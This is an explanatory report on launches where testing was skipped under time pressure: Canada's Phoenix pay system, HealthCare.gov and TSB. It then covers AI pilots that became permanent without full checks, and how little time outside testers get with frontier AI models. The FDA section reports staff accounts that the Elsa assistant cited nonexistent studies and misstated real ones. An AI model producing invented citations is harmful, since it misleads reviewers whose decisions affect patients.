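Outsiders know little about which tests Maven has passed, but investigators have reconstructed three civilian software failures almost check by check. They read internal messages and test records, and interviewed staff, after the launches of Canada's Phoenix pay system (2016), the US health insurance website HealthCare.gov (2013) and a new computer platform at the British bank TSB (2018).

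None of these was an AI system, but an AI system also needs enough computing capacity, correct data, secure accounts and working links to other software. An organization that runs out of time to check those things will probably run out of time to check the model too. In these cases, the organizations launched the planned system unfinished rather than adopting an interim tool.

### Phoenix and the canceled pilot

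In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, hired IBM in 2011 to adapt a commercial payroll product, which became Phoenix. The Treasury Board had approved C$155 million to build and introduce it, but in spring 2012 IBM put the price at C$274 million.

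The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that the three executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. Rather than ask for more money, they agreed with IBM to remove some functions, leave others untested, assign fewer people and shorten the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two.

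The department had listed 984 functions that pay advisors, who process pay and correct errors, would need at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found 30 missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests and were not retested. About 46 of the 111 functions, or 41%, were therefore missing or had failed their only test. The department treated the other planned safeguards similarly.

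| Safeguard | What happened before launch |
|---|---|
| Test of the whole system | The department did not run one, and pay advisors did not finish their final tests |
| Pilot in one department | The executives canceled it in June 2015 |
| Security | The department knew of high risks but did not expect to address them until December 2016 |
| Privacy assessment | A preliminary version in 2012 identified four high risks, and the department did not complete the final version |
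| Outside review of readiness | The executives approved the questions and the interviewees, all of whom worked on the project |
| Contingency plan | The department finished it less than two weeks before launch and did not test it |

The pilot would have shown how Phoenix worked in a real department while the old system kept paying people. The executives canceled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch. Those defects justified postponing the pilot, but not starting eight months later with 34 departments instead of one.

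By then the government had already cut much of its capacity to process pay. It expected Phoenix and a new pay center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, to save C$70 million a year, mostly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisor positions with 550 positions at the center, including 460 advisors. Many experienced advisors did not move there. In July 2015 the department knew that each advisor in Miramichi could handle about 150 employees' files, fewer than the average of 184 before centralization. The plan required each advisor to handle 400 once Phoenix was running. The center already had 92,000 files and could manage only about 69,000, yet the executives went ahead with transferring another 92,000.

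On January 29, 2016, the department responsible for Phoenix briefed more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers, the senior officials who run Canadian departments. Fourteen departments and agencies had just raised serious concerns, including about incomplete and failed tests. The department's representatives assured the officials that they had solved these problems or had procedures to deal with them. They also warned that waiting was risky because there was not enough money or staff to keep the old system going. That was partly true, because the government had let the staff go before it knew whether Phoenix worked.

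Two weeks later, the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old and new systems side by side. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. On February 18 they told their deputy minister that everything was ready, without mentioning Gartner's warnings. He had no independent source of information. The executives may have believed what they told him, since the auditors question whether they fully understood the problems.

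Phoenix went live six days later. By June 2017 the government had overpaid or underpaid its employees by a total of more than C$520 million. About half of the employees had a pay error in April 2017, up from 30% a year earlier.

The auditors cite no law or contract that required a launch in February 2016. The executives made the early cuts in 2012, before development began, so budget pressure explains those cuts better than lateness does. Lateness better explains the canceled pilot, since the executives would have had to delay the launch to keep it.

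Canada now plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, at a cost of more than C$4.2 billion. In January 2026 the department shortened the rollout by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for several years. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* covers an audit in which Auditor General Karen Hogan warned the department to manage the risks of the shorter schedule to avoid repeating the Phoenix pay problems. The pay center had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025, and errors in those could carry over into Dayforce.

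Hogan thinks the government has managed the project well so far, and planning will continue until June 2027, so there is time to adjust. The department also has a sensible reason for hurrying. But a shorter rollout gives the first departments less time to discover faults before the others join.

### The launch date that staff mistook for law

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the US government to run an insurance marketplace for people in states that did not set up their own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), planned to open the marketplace's website on October 1, 2013. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, but HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's internal watchdog, found that some staff and contractors thought it required the October date.

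The launch date was a political commitment. The White House had promised it publicly, and some officials feared that a delay would strengthen efforts in Congress to repeal the law. CMS leaders never formally discussed postponing the launch, although the agency had opened an earlier Medicare website three weeks late. CMS could legally have waited a few weeks, but not much longer, because people needed time to enroll before January.

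CMS had spent so long settling policy that programmers often started work without firm instructions. GAO examined 37 requirements for the part of the system that handled eligibility and enrollment. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What went wrong with HealthCare.gov*, CMS had approved nine of them before development and eight after sending them to the developers, and never approved the other 20. CMS was still making decisions about the Medicaid application in June 2013, less than four months before launch.

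By August, CMS technical staff and contractors knew they could not finish testing the site's functions in time. CMS never completed an end-to-end test, in which testers follow a customer's whole path through the site, because the parts arrived too late. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor said. A CMS official described the launch as a test and expected to fix problems afterward, as the agency had done with other large programs.

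Such a test might have revealed a misunderstanding between CMS and QSSI, the contractor that built the login system. CMS postponed a tool for comparing insurance plans because it gave inaccurate information. QSSI had thought the tool would let people look at plans without an account, but CMS had always intended it to require one. QSSI later said it had not known that every visitor would have to pass through its system, so it had planned too little capacity.

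On September 26, limited testing showed that the website could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS asked another contractor to double the computing capacity within three days. The contractor rented planes to bring in equipment from around the world, and by September 30 a CMS official had reported that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

The security checks were also unfinished. On September 24, the agency's chief information security officer warned that the main enrollment system did not reasonably meet security requirements, citing a lack of testing. The chief information officer would normally have signed the authorization to operate, but because the risk was unusual, the head of CMS signed an interim one on September 27. It allowed the system to run for six months on condition that CMS completed the security tests and monitored it continuously. GAO later found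 that the website had also gone live with incomplete security plans and privacy documents.

This was still the best-handled omission of the three cases. A senior official accepted the risk in writing for a limited time, and the agency ran the additional tests in December and signed a full authorization in March. People who used the site in October had no such choice, since they had to enter personal information before those tests were done.

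CMS had received 18 detailed written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. The technical staff saw one consultant's reports and senior officials saw another's, so neither group had all the information. Technical staff also stopped passing on some bad news, partly because they expected to eventually succeed and partly because they were too busy to answer questions. One official wrote of "thinking and hoping that the next thing will solve more issues". Two days before launch, the head of CMS told the US chief technology officer that the site would be ready.

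HealthCare.gov began to fail within two hours of opening. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as CMS had expected, and only six managed to choose an insurance plan on the first day. The software also sometimes asked the database for information more than 100 times when one or two requests would have been enough, so adding computers could not fully make up for the bad code.

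Fierce Healthcare's *GAO rips for continued flaws* quotes GAO's conclusion that CMS lacked "reasonable assurance" that the system would perform as intended. Of the three failures, HealthCare.gov most closely fits the pattern of a late project with a fixed end date. Policy delays used up the time for building and testing, and politics kept the date from moving.

### How CMS repaired HealthCare.gov, and at what cost

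Three weeks after the launch, the government put a new manager in charge and brought in engineers from leading technology companies. They decided to repair the existing code instead of starting again. CMS staff and contractors worked as one team. They had often learned of outages from CNN, one engineer recalled, but new tools now let them see when parts of the site failed.

The site worked 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By then it could handle more than 35,000 users at once, and an online waiting room held any others when the site was full. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by December 28, and 5.4 million had by the time enrollment closed in the spring.

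An organization can repair a badly premature release within two months, as happened with HealthCare.gov, but few organizations could get the same help. HealthCare.gov's visible failures also mostly kept people from using the site, and many could return later or apply by phone. A payroll system that issues wrong amounts can add new errors every payday, and someone must find and correct them.

The repair was expensive, but its exact cost is hard to determine. The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014, but that increase covers new requirements as well as repairs. CMS had agreed to reimburse the main software contractor's allowable costs, so it paid that company to correct defects in its own work. According to GAO (2014), CMS withheld only about $267,000 of the fee the company requested. A contract with the replacement company grew from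 $91 million in January 2014 to more than $175 million by June.

Some of the harm was less visible. CMS moved staff from other programs, and several key people left because of the strain. In February 2014 the system still could not resolve about 2.6 million of the 2.9 million inconsistencies in applications, such as an income or Social Security number that did not match government records. Most visitors could use the website by then, but CMS could not be sure that everyone was getting the right financial help.

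For the next enrollment period, CMS cut about half of the features that managers had requested. It also set a date, more than five weeks before opening, after which programmers could only fix faults that testers found. Officials had cut features in 2013 too, but only in the last two months, too late to save much time.

### The data center that TSB did not test

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems under an agreement that could last until July 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to profit from moving TSB to a version of its own platform. That November, Sabadell announced that the move would be complete by the end of 2017. TSB's board maintained that TSB would not move until it was ready, but the bank's planners worked backward from Sabadell's date.

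The Financial Conduct Authority, one of TSB's two regulators, explains its fine against the bank in a *Final Notice* (2022), which describes a program that was late from the outset. On September 20, 2017, TSB decided it needed a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing the plan, it announced that it would move to the new software in the first quarter of 2018. The new plan soon fell behind as well.

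TSB had planned to run different types of tests mostly one after another. To keep to the schedule, it ran some at the same time and changed the scope of others. This meant some results could become invalid if engineers changed the software in the meantime. Testing ended only the day before TSB decided to go ahead.

The most damaging omission was a test of internet and mobile banking with both new data centers running together. The two centers were to share the work of these services, but around the end of February 2018, TSB decided not to run the test. The equipment already supported some live services, and Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem* reports that Sabis, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, advised testing only one center to avoid interrupting cash machines. TSB considered the risk that the test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of skipping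 it.

TSB (2019) acknowledges that parts of the two data centers were configured differently, although they were meant to be identical. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the missing test would probably have exposed the fault.

Lateness does not fully explain this decision. Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report* summarizes an investigation by Slaughter and May, a law firm that TSB's board hired. The firm found that TSB had no separate environment for performance testing, so it had to test on equipment that customers were already using. With more time, TSB could have built a separate environment, but only if it had seen the need for one. The firm also found that TSB lowered its target load for internet banking when the system failed to handle that load in tests. The schedule is not the only possible reason for that change either.

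TSB's board had a lot of evidence that seemed reassuring, including nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. But the pilot group was only about 0.03% the size of TSB's customer base of 5.2 million, so the pilot could test whether the services worked but not whether they would work under a full load. The letter from Sabis combined facts about completed work with statements of what Sabis expected or intended. Most of the supporting letters from its critical suppliers listed unfinished tasks or tests.

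Paul Pester, then TSB's chief executive, said the decision to test only one center was "kept from me and the rest of the TSB board" (Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019)). This is consistent with the regulator's account, in which TSB treated the decision as purely technical and made it outside the proper committee. The board could still have asked more about the schedule. Slaughter and May criticized it for not raising "common sense challenges", according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*.

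TSB and the law firm Slaughter and May still disagree about how ready the software was. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 defects that were open when the platform went live. TSB argued that only 98 of the defects in its own count were relevant to the move, and the firm replied that TSB had wrongly excluded several major categories.

TSB moved its customers from Lloyds' systems to a new platform over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. Its engineers transferred the account data successfully, but they could not switch back if the new platform failed. On Monday only about 10% of attempted internet banking logins succeeded. Customers then called TSB or went to its branches, where other faults slowed the staff down. Callers who reached the automated phone system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up.

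Lunn (2019) reports in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks. Lunn puts the total cost to TSB at £330 million, and Tech Monitor gives £366 million. TSB did not return to normal until December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

TSB itself had set the date it tried so hard to keep. No law required it, and the agreement with Lloyds had six years left when TSB moved. Sabadell wanted the savings, and both banks had announced their plans, so a further delay would have been embarrassing as well as expensive.

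In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for failing to manage the move and the risks of relying on Sabis. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis properly.

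## How do AI pilots in hospitals, agencies and companies become permanent without a full check?

TSB moved its customers to the new platform over a single weekend, so somebody had to decide to go ahead. An AI tool that starts as a pilot can go from 20 users to 2,000 through a series of small approvals, so nobody may ever have to make that decision.

Suppose a hospital's new records system, which will include software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, is a year late. A supplier offers a similar tool on a free trial, and a manager lets 20 doctors try it for three months. The rules are light because the trial is small and the doctors read each note before signing it. The doctors like the tool, their colleagues ask for it, and the manager finds it hard to refuse them. Soon the hospital books more patients each day, because notes take less time, and lets its typists go. The tool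 now stays in use by default, because nobody set a date for deciding whether to continue and stopping would mean cancelling appointments and rehiring typists.

A check that was reasonable for a trial can be far too small for a whole hospital, and adding users doesn't produce more evidence unless someone collects it. Suppose an AI tool that drafts doctors' notes leaves out an allergy in one note out of 2,000, and during the trial someone compared 500 notes with recordings. There is about a 22% chance that those 500 included even one such omission. If 20 doctors write 15 notes a day each, the fault occurs about once a week. With 2,000 doctors, it occurs about 15 times a day.

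In spring 2020, dozens of US hospitals similarly extended an existing tool to COVID-19 patients before they had validated it for that disease. They were hurried by the pandemic rather than by a late product. The tool, the records company Epic's "deterioration index", is a score that estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. Singh and colleagues (2021) later tested it on 392 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*. When they compared a patient who deteriorated with one who didn't, the first had the higher score about 79% of the time. At a high threshold, 74% of flagged patients deteriorated, but the flag caught only 39% of all those who did. Doctors could use such a score to decide whom to watch first, but not to assume that unflagged patients were safe.

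### Note-taking software in the English health service

In April 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, promoted AI note-taking to doctors and set minimum standards for it, according to BusinessCloud. Many doctors were soon using products that didn't meet the standards, often on free trials or without formal commissioning. In June the national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned in a letter that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*.

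In *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), Essex LMC, a committee that represents family doctors, says a practice must choose a product registered as at least a Class 1 medical device and complete clinical safety and data protection assessments before using it. Manufacturers generally vouch for their own products in Class 1, the lowest risk class, so registration alone is little evidence of how often a note is wrong. The practice's own assessment matters more, but a free trial makes it easy to skip.

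Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) reports that Price-Forbes also warned that liability for a non-compliant tool would fall on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician. That gives doctors a reason to be careful, but a family doctor has little means of testing speech software. NHS England did not open a registry of suppliers until January 16, 2026, seven months after the warning, and it planned to publish risk assessment templates during 2026 and 2027. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, so a practice still has to do its own checks. In July 2026 NHS England was still writing to hospitals about how medical device rules apply to these products, in its *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

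This case comes closer than most to showing that people used AI early because an official alternative was late. NHS England encouraged doctors to want the software months before it gave them a registry of suppliers. But there is no sign that NHS England missed a planned date for the registry, and some doctors would probably have used a free tool anyway if it saved them an hour of typing. The only public measure of how many doctors used such tools is the word "widely" in the letter.

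### When staff don't wait for the official tool

An employee whose company promises an approved assistant next spring can start using a public chatbot today. The company then has an unapproved pilot. Security staff have no log of what people typed, and nobody has tested the tool for the work.

The best survey of this habit is probably *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, using online panels matched to each country's population by age, sex and region. Among employees who used AI at work, almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting company information into public tools, and two-thirds said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

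People may underreport breaking rules, and online panels miss people who are rarely online. The survey also didn't establish whether an official tool was late, which is a bigger weakness for the question of delay. Some of these employees may have had an approved assistant and preferred another.

Managers still have a good reason to hurry when staff are already using unapproved chatbots. An approved chatbot with known faults may be safer than a dozen public ones that nobody monitors, which was part of the Air Force's reasoning for NIPRGPT. This argument supports giving people an approved tool quickly, but not letting them use it for everything before anyone has tested it.

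### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

On May 8, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs, announced an order for all its centers to adopt AI, with a target of June 30, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA teases faster approval times with new agency-wide AI tool* (2025). Less than a month later, on June 2, the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. Commissioner Marty Makary said the launch followed a "very successful pilot program" with scientific reviewers and was "ahead of schedule and under budget".

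*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that two days after the launch of Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, some staff found it accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers. Later in June, FDA officials told a conference that they had taken critical steps to stop Elsa from hallucinating, or inventing things (Regulatory Focus, 2025). In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist or misrepresented real ones. One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

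Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The FDA said the information it had given CNN was mischaracterized, but Makary also conceded that Elsa, like other such models, could "potentially hallucinate" (both replies are in Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* quotes the agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceding much the same a month after the conference.

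Neither three anonymous employees nor a commissioner who calls the pilot a success can establish how often Elsa was wrong. Reviewers would have learned much more from its error rate on a few hundred questions with known answers. They would also have needed to know which tasks the test covered. The launch announcement described Elsa as speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans and helping to pick inspection targets. Makary later told CNN that most staff used it for its "organization abilities", including finding studies and summarizing meetings, according to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*. When Elsa finds studies, a reviewer can catch an invented one by looking it up. Misstated results from a real study take longer to catch, because somebody has to read the study.

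Makary set the June 30 target for Elsa himself and released it four weeks early, which left less time to deal with any problems his staff might have found in June. Elsa was not a substitute for a delayed system. The FDA released improved versions over the following months, but staff still had to collect and enter data by hand, so Elsa mostly remained an aid to their work.

### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

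The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, gave clinicians two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Clinicians could use both with patient information. In January 2026, the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned of a risk to patients. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from these tools. The people who introduced them had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

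The full review followed in June. Staff had built an app for sharing prompts, the instructions that users type. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patients' records. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) contrasts the chat tools with Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts notes. Although the scribe was only in a limited pilot, the department classed it as high-impact and required monitoring, human oversight and testing before deployment. The chat tools were open to everyone, but the department didn't class them as high-impact, so none of those requirements applied.

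VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and expected users to manage the risk. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that a clinician may copy into a patient's record. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those errors were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one such error. The study tested a different setup, so the VA's rate could be higher or lower, and the department had not measured it.

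The department's incident reports would not have revealed a problem either. The inspectors searched the patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But the reporting form had no category for AI, and the department couldn't tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. If a faulty summary had led a doctor to miss an allergy, the system would probably have recorded only the doctor's mistake.

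The VA's reasons had little to do with delay. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". There is also no obvious point at which to test a general tool for clinical use, because nobody designed it for clinical work. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, but they used prompts that others had reviewed, and they checked the results against the originals.

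The department agreed to write rules for clinical use by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. The rules would cover performance tests, monitoring and training. The department agreed only in principle to the recommendation to define which clinical uses are allowed.

### A bank that cut jobs before the tool had proved itself

Commonwealth Bank of Australia went further and moved to cut staff before it had properly assessed whether it still needed them. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was answering calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized, and admitted that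 its assessment of the jobs had been inadequate.

The bank's reversal shows that it had misjudged how much work would remain, not that the bot answered callers badly, and the bank kept the bot. It could correct the mistake easily because it noticed within weeks, when most of the experienced staff were still available. The Canadian government discovered the same kind of mistake after its pay advisors had left. No late project forced the bank's decision, and the wish to save money is enough to explain it.

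### How the federal rules treat pilots

A rule can prevent this drift by requiring a decision before a pilot grows. The US government's rule for civilian agencies is the budget office's April 2025 memorandum, also known as M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), named here for the budget director who signed it. It gave agencies one year, until April 3, 2026, to apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. Its exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration was not in the government's 2024 rules, according to Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*

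An agency that can't meet a requirement can use a waiver or a pilot exemption, and the pilot exemption is much easier. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must show in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, publish a summary, and certify every year that the waiver remains valid. For a pilot, the officer certifies that it may go forward and keeps a central record, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to renew that certification. A pilot that nobody ends can therefore keep its exemption with less paperwork than a waiver, though someone could object that its duration is no longer "limited".

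Agencies' third option is to decide that a use isn't high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. In 2025, agencies determined that 110 of their listed uses were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories the memorandum presumes are (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Some of those decisions are surely right, since a tool that sorts files for a judge isn't deciding the case. But an official can say of almost any tool that a human makes the final decision. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)).

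FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The table lists some of the answers and inventory changes reported in its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position around April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
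| NASA | One high-impact use, with its independent review incomplete |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
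| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

FedScoop found very few waivers in use. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't consider the tool high-impact. Few waivers could mean that agencies complied, or that they found it easier to change a tool's label. The VA's good result is also incomplete, because its 90 uses don't include the chat tools that worried its inspector general. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general said it needed to classify high-impact uses better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

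The deadline had some effect. As it approached, several agencies filled in inventory entries or withdrew tools, which they had not done when they had only guidance to follow. Even so, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculated from the agencies' 2025 inventories that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. These entries are imperfect evidence of testing, since an agency may have run a test without recording it or recorded a test that was inadequate.

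In July, Homeland Security updated its inventory and relabeled an operational tool as a pilot, the reverse of the usual path. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's tool for capturing and analyzing license plates had been operational since September 2025. The new inventory lists it as a pilot and omits the entries on safeguards, which had all been marked "in progress", without giving a reason (FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026)). The agency may have reduced the tool to a small trial, but if it only changed the label, a tool that should have met the requirements or shut down in April could keep running without meeting them. The same update retired a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water, which had been operational since September 2024 but was still listed as a pilot in the January inventory.

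### Most pilots may simply end

All these cases involve tools that stayed in use, and one could collect as many about tools that were dropped. Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system, ended a pilot of AI for its cancer registry when accuracy stalled near 80%. Other hospital systems have dropped tools including a virtual navigator for patients and AI cameras meant to prevent falls (Bruce, 2026, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*). If nearly all pilots are dropped, drift into permanent use is a minor problem.

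The most quoted figure, that 95% of organizations get no return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 leaders at conferences and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. None of these is a random sample, and companies have reasons to be selective about which projects they announce. The figure also measures profit, so a tool that thousands of people use every day can count as a failure. For custom-built tools, the report found that 20% of organizations had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. That means a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot went on to regular use, a much higher share than the 95% figure suggests.

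S&P Global's 2025 survey used a better sample, about 1,000 professionals in North America and Europe. Respondents reported that the average organization abandoned 46% of its AI trials before production. That figure relies on people's estimates of their own companies' projects, but it is probably closer to the truth. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) covers a study by Google's cloud business, which describes health care organizations struggling to expand their pilots because of unpredictable costs and technical complexity. Google has a commercial interest here because it wants to sell services to those organizations.

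The federal inventory lists about 3,600 AI uses. Roughly 9% are retired, and nearly 60% of those with a reported status are pilots or not yet deployed. These figures don't show what share of pilots become permanent. Measuring that would require tracking the same projects from year to year, and some agencies don't give projects the identification numbers needed to do so.

Perhaps about half of pilots end, but the reasons matter more than the number. Nebraska Medicine stopped its pilot because it measured the tool's accuracy and found it too low. According to Bruce, other hospital systems dropped tools because patients ignored them or because Epic's own software made them redundant. Cancelling pilots over cost or lack of interest removes tools that people don't want, but it doesn't remove a popular tool that is wrong in one note out of 2,000.

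## How much time do testers get before a frontier AI model is released?

Outside testers often have a week or two to test a general-purpose AI model before its release, and sometimes only a few days. Many of the AI tools in hospitals and government offices run on such models, which a few companies train. A hospital that buys one of these tools can't repeat the safety tests on the underlying model, so it depends on the tests that the developer and outside testers ran before release.

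Frontier AI releases are a related but distinct case, because a delay in development is rarely the known reason for rushed testing. The pressure comes mostly from rivals' releases and companies' own launch dates. Delays may matter more than outsiders can see, because AI companies seldom publish their planned dates. If training overran by a month and the launch date held, outside testers would notice only that they had less time.

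### Access windows since 2025

The table's figures for all but the last two models come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, who collected them from testers' own reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their models. An AI model helped with the collection, and miclchen spot-checked the results. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

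Three of the testers are private organizations. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio studies biological risks. The fourth, listed as the UK institute, is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
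| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
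| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | UK institute | None before release |

Testing periods have not shrunk steadily. METR spent three times as long on GPT-5 as on GPT-4.5, and some testing periods were already short before 2025. In September 2024, METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for six days before its evaluation ended.

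Testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, includes the companies' survey answers. OpenAI answered that the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester to GPT-5.5 was between two and three weeks, so at least one tester had longer than SecureBio's eight days. Google DeepMind gave the same answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table includes only disclosed windows, so it can't show what is typical.

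Apollo Research also worked on Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the right experiments, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. This decision was more useful to readers of the system card than a hasty clean result would have been, but it didn't delay the release.

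### The EU's 20 business days

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, dated July 2025, calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, as miclchen quotes it. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says the same period is often necessary for substantially new systems.

The European testing period is 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. GPT-5's testers came closest to getting that long. METR received its first version of the model on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, but METR delivered preliminary results on August 1. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the European period.

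A shorter window in the table doesn't prove that a company broke the code, because the code allows exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories don't need outside evaluators if they have shown that a model is as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. It makes sense to spend less time testing a model that differs little from its predecessor. A developer's own staff may also have tested a model for much longer than any outsider.

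### Why a day of access is not a day of work

Suppose a company sends a tester a model on Monday morning and wants results by the end of Friday. Connecting the model to the test software takes a day, and checking and writing up the results takes another, which leaves three days for tests. On Wednesday the company sends a newer version. The tester can either keep testing the old version and report on a model nobody will use, or start again with two days left and no time to write up the results.

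Usage limits can reduce testing time as much as a short testing window does. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they capped outside testers' use, though at higher levels than ordinary customers'. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its limits.

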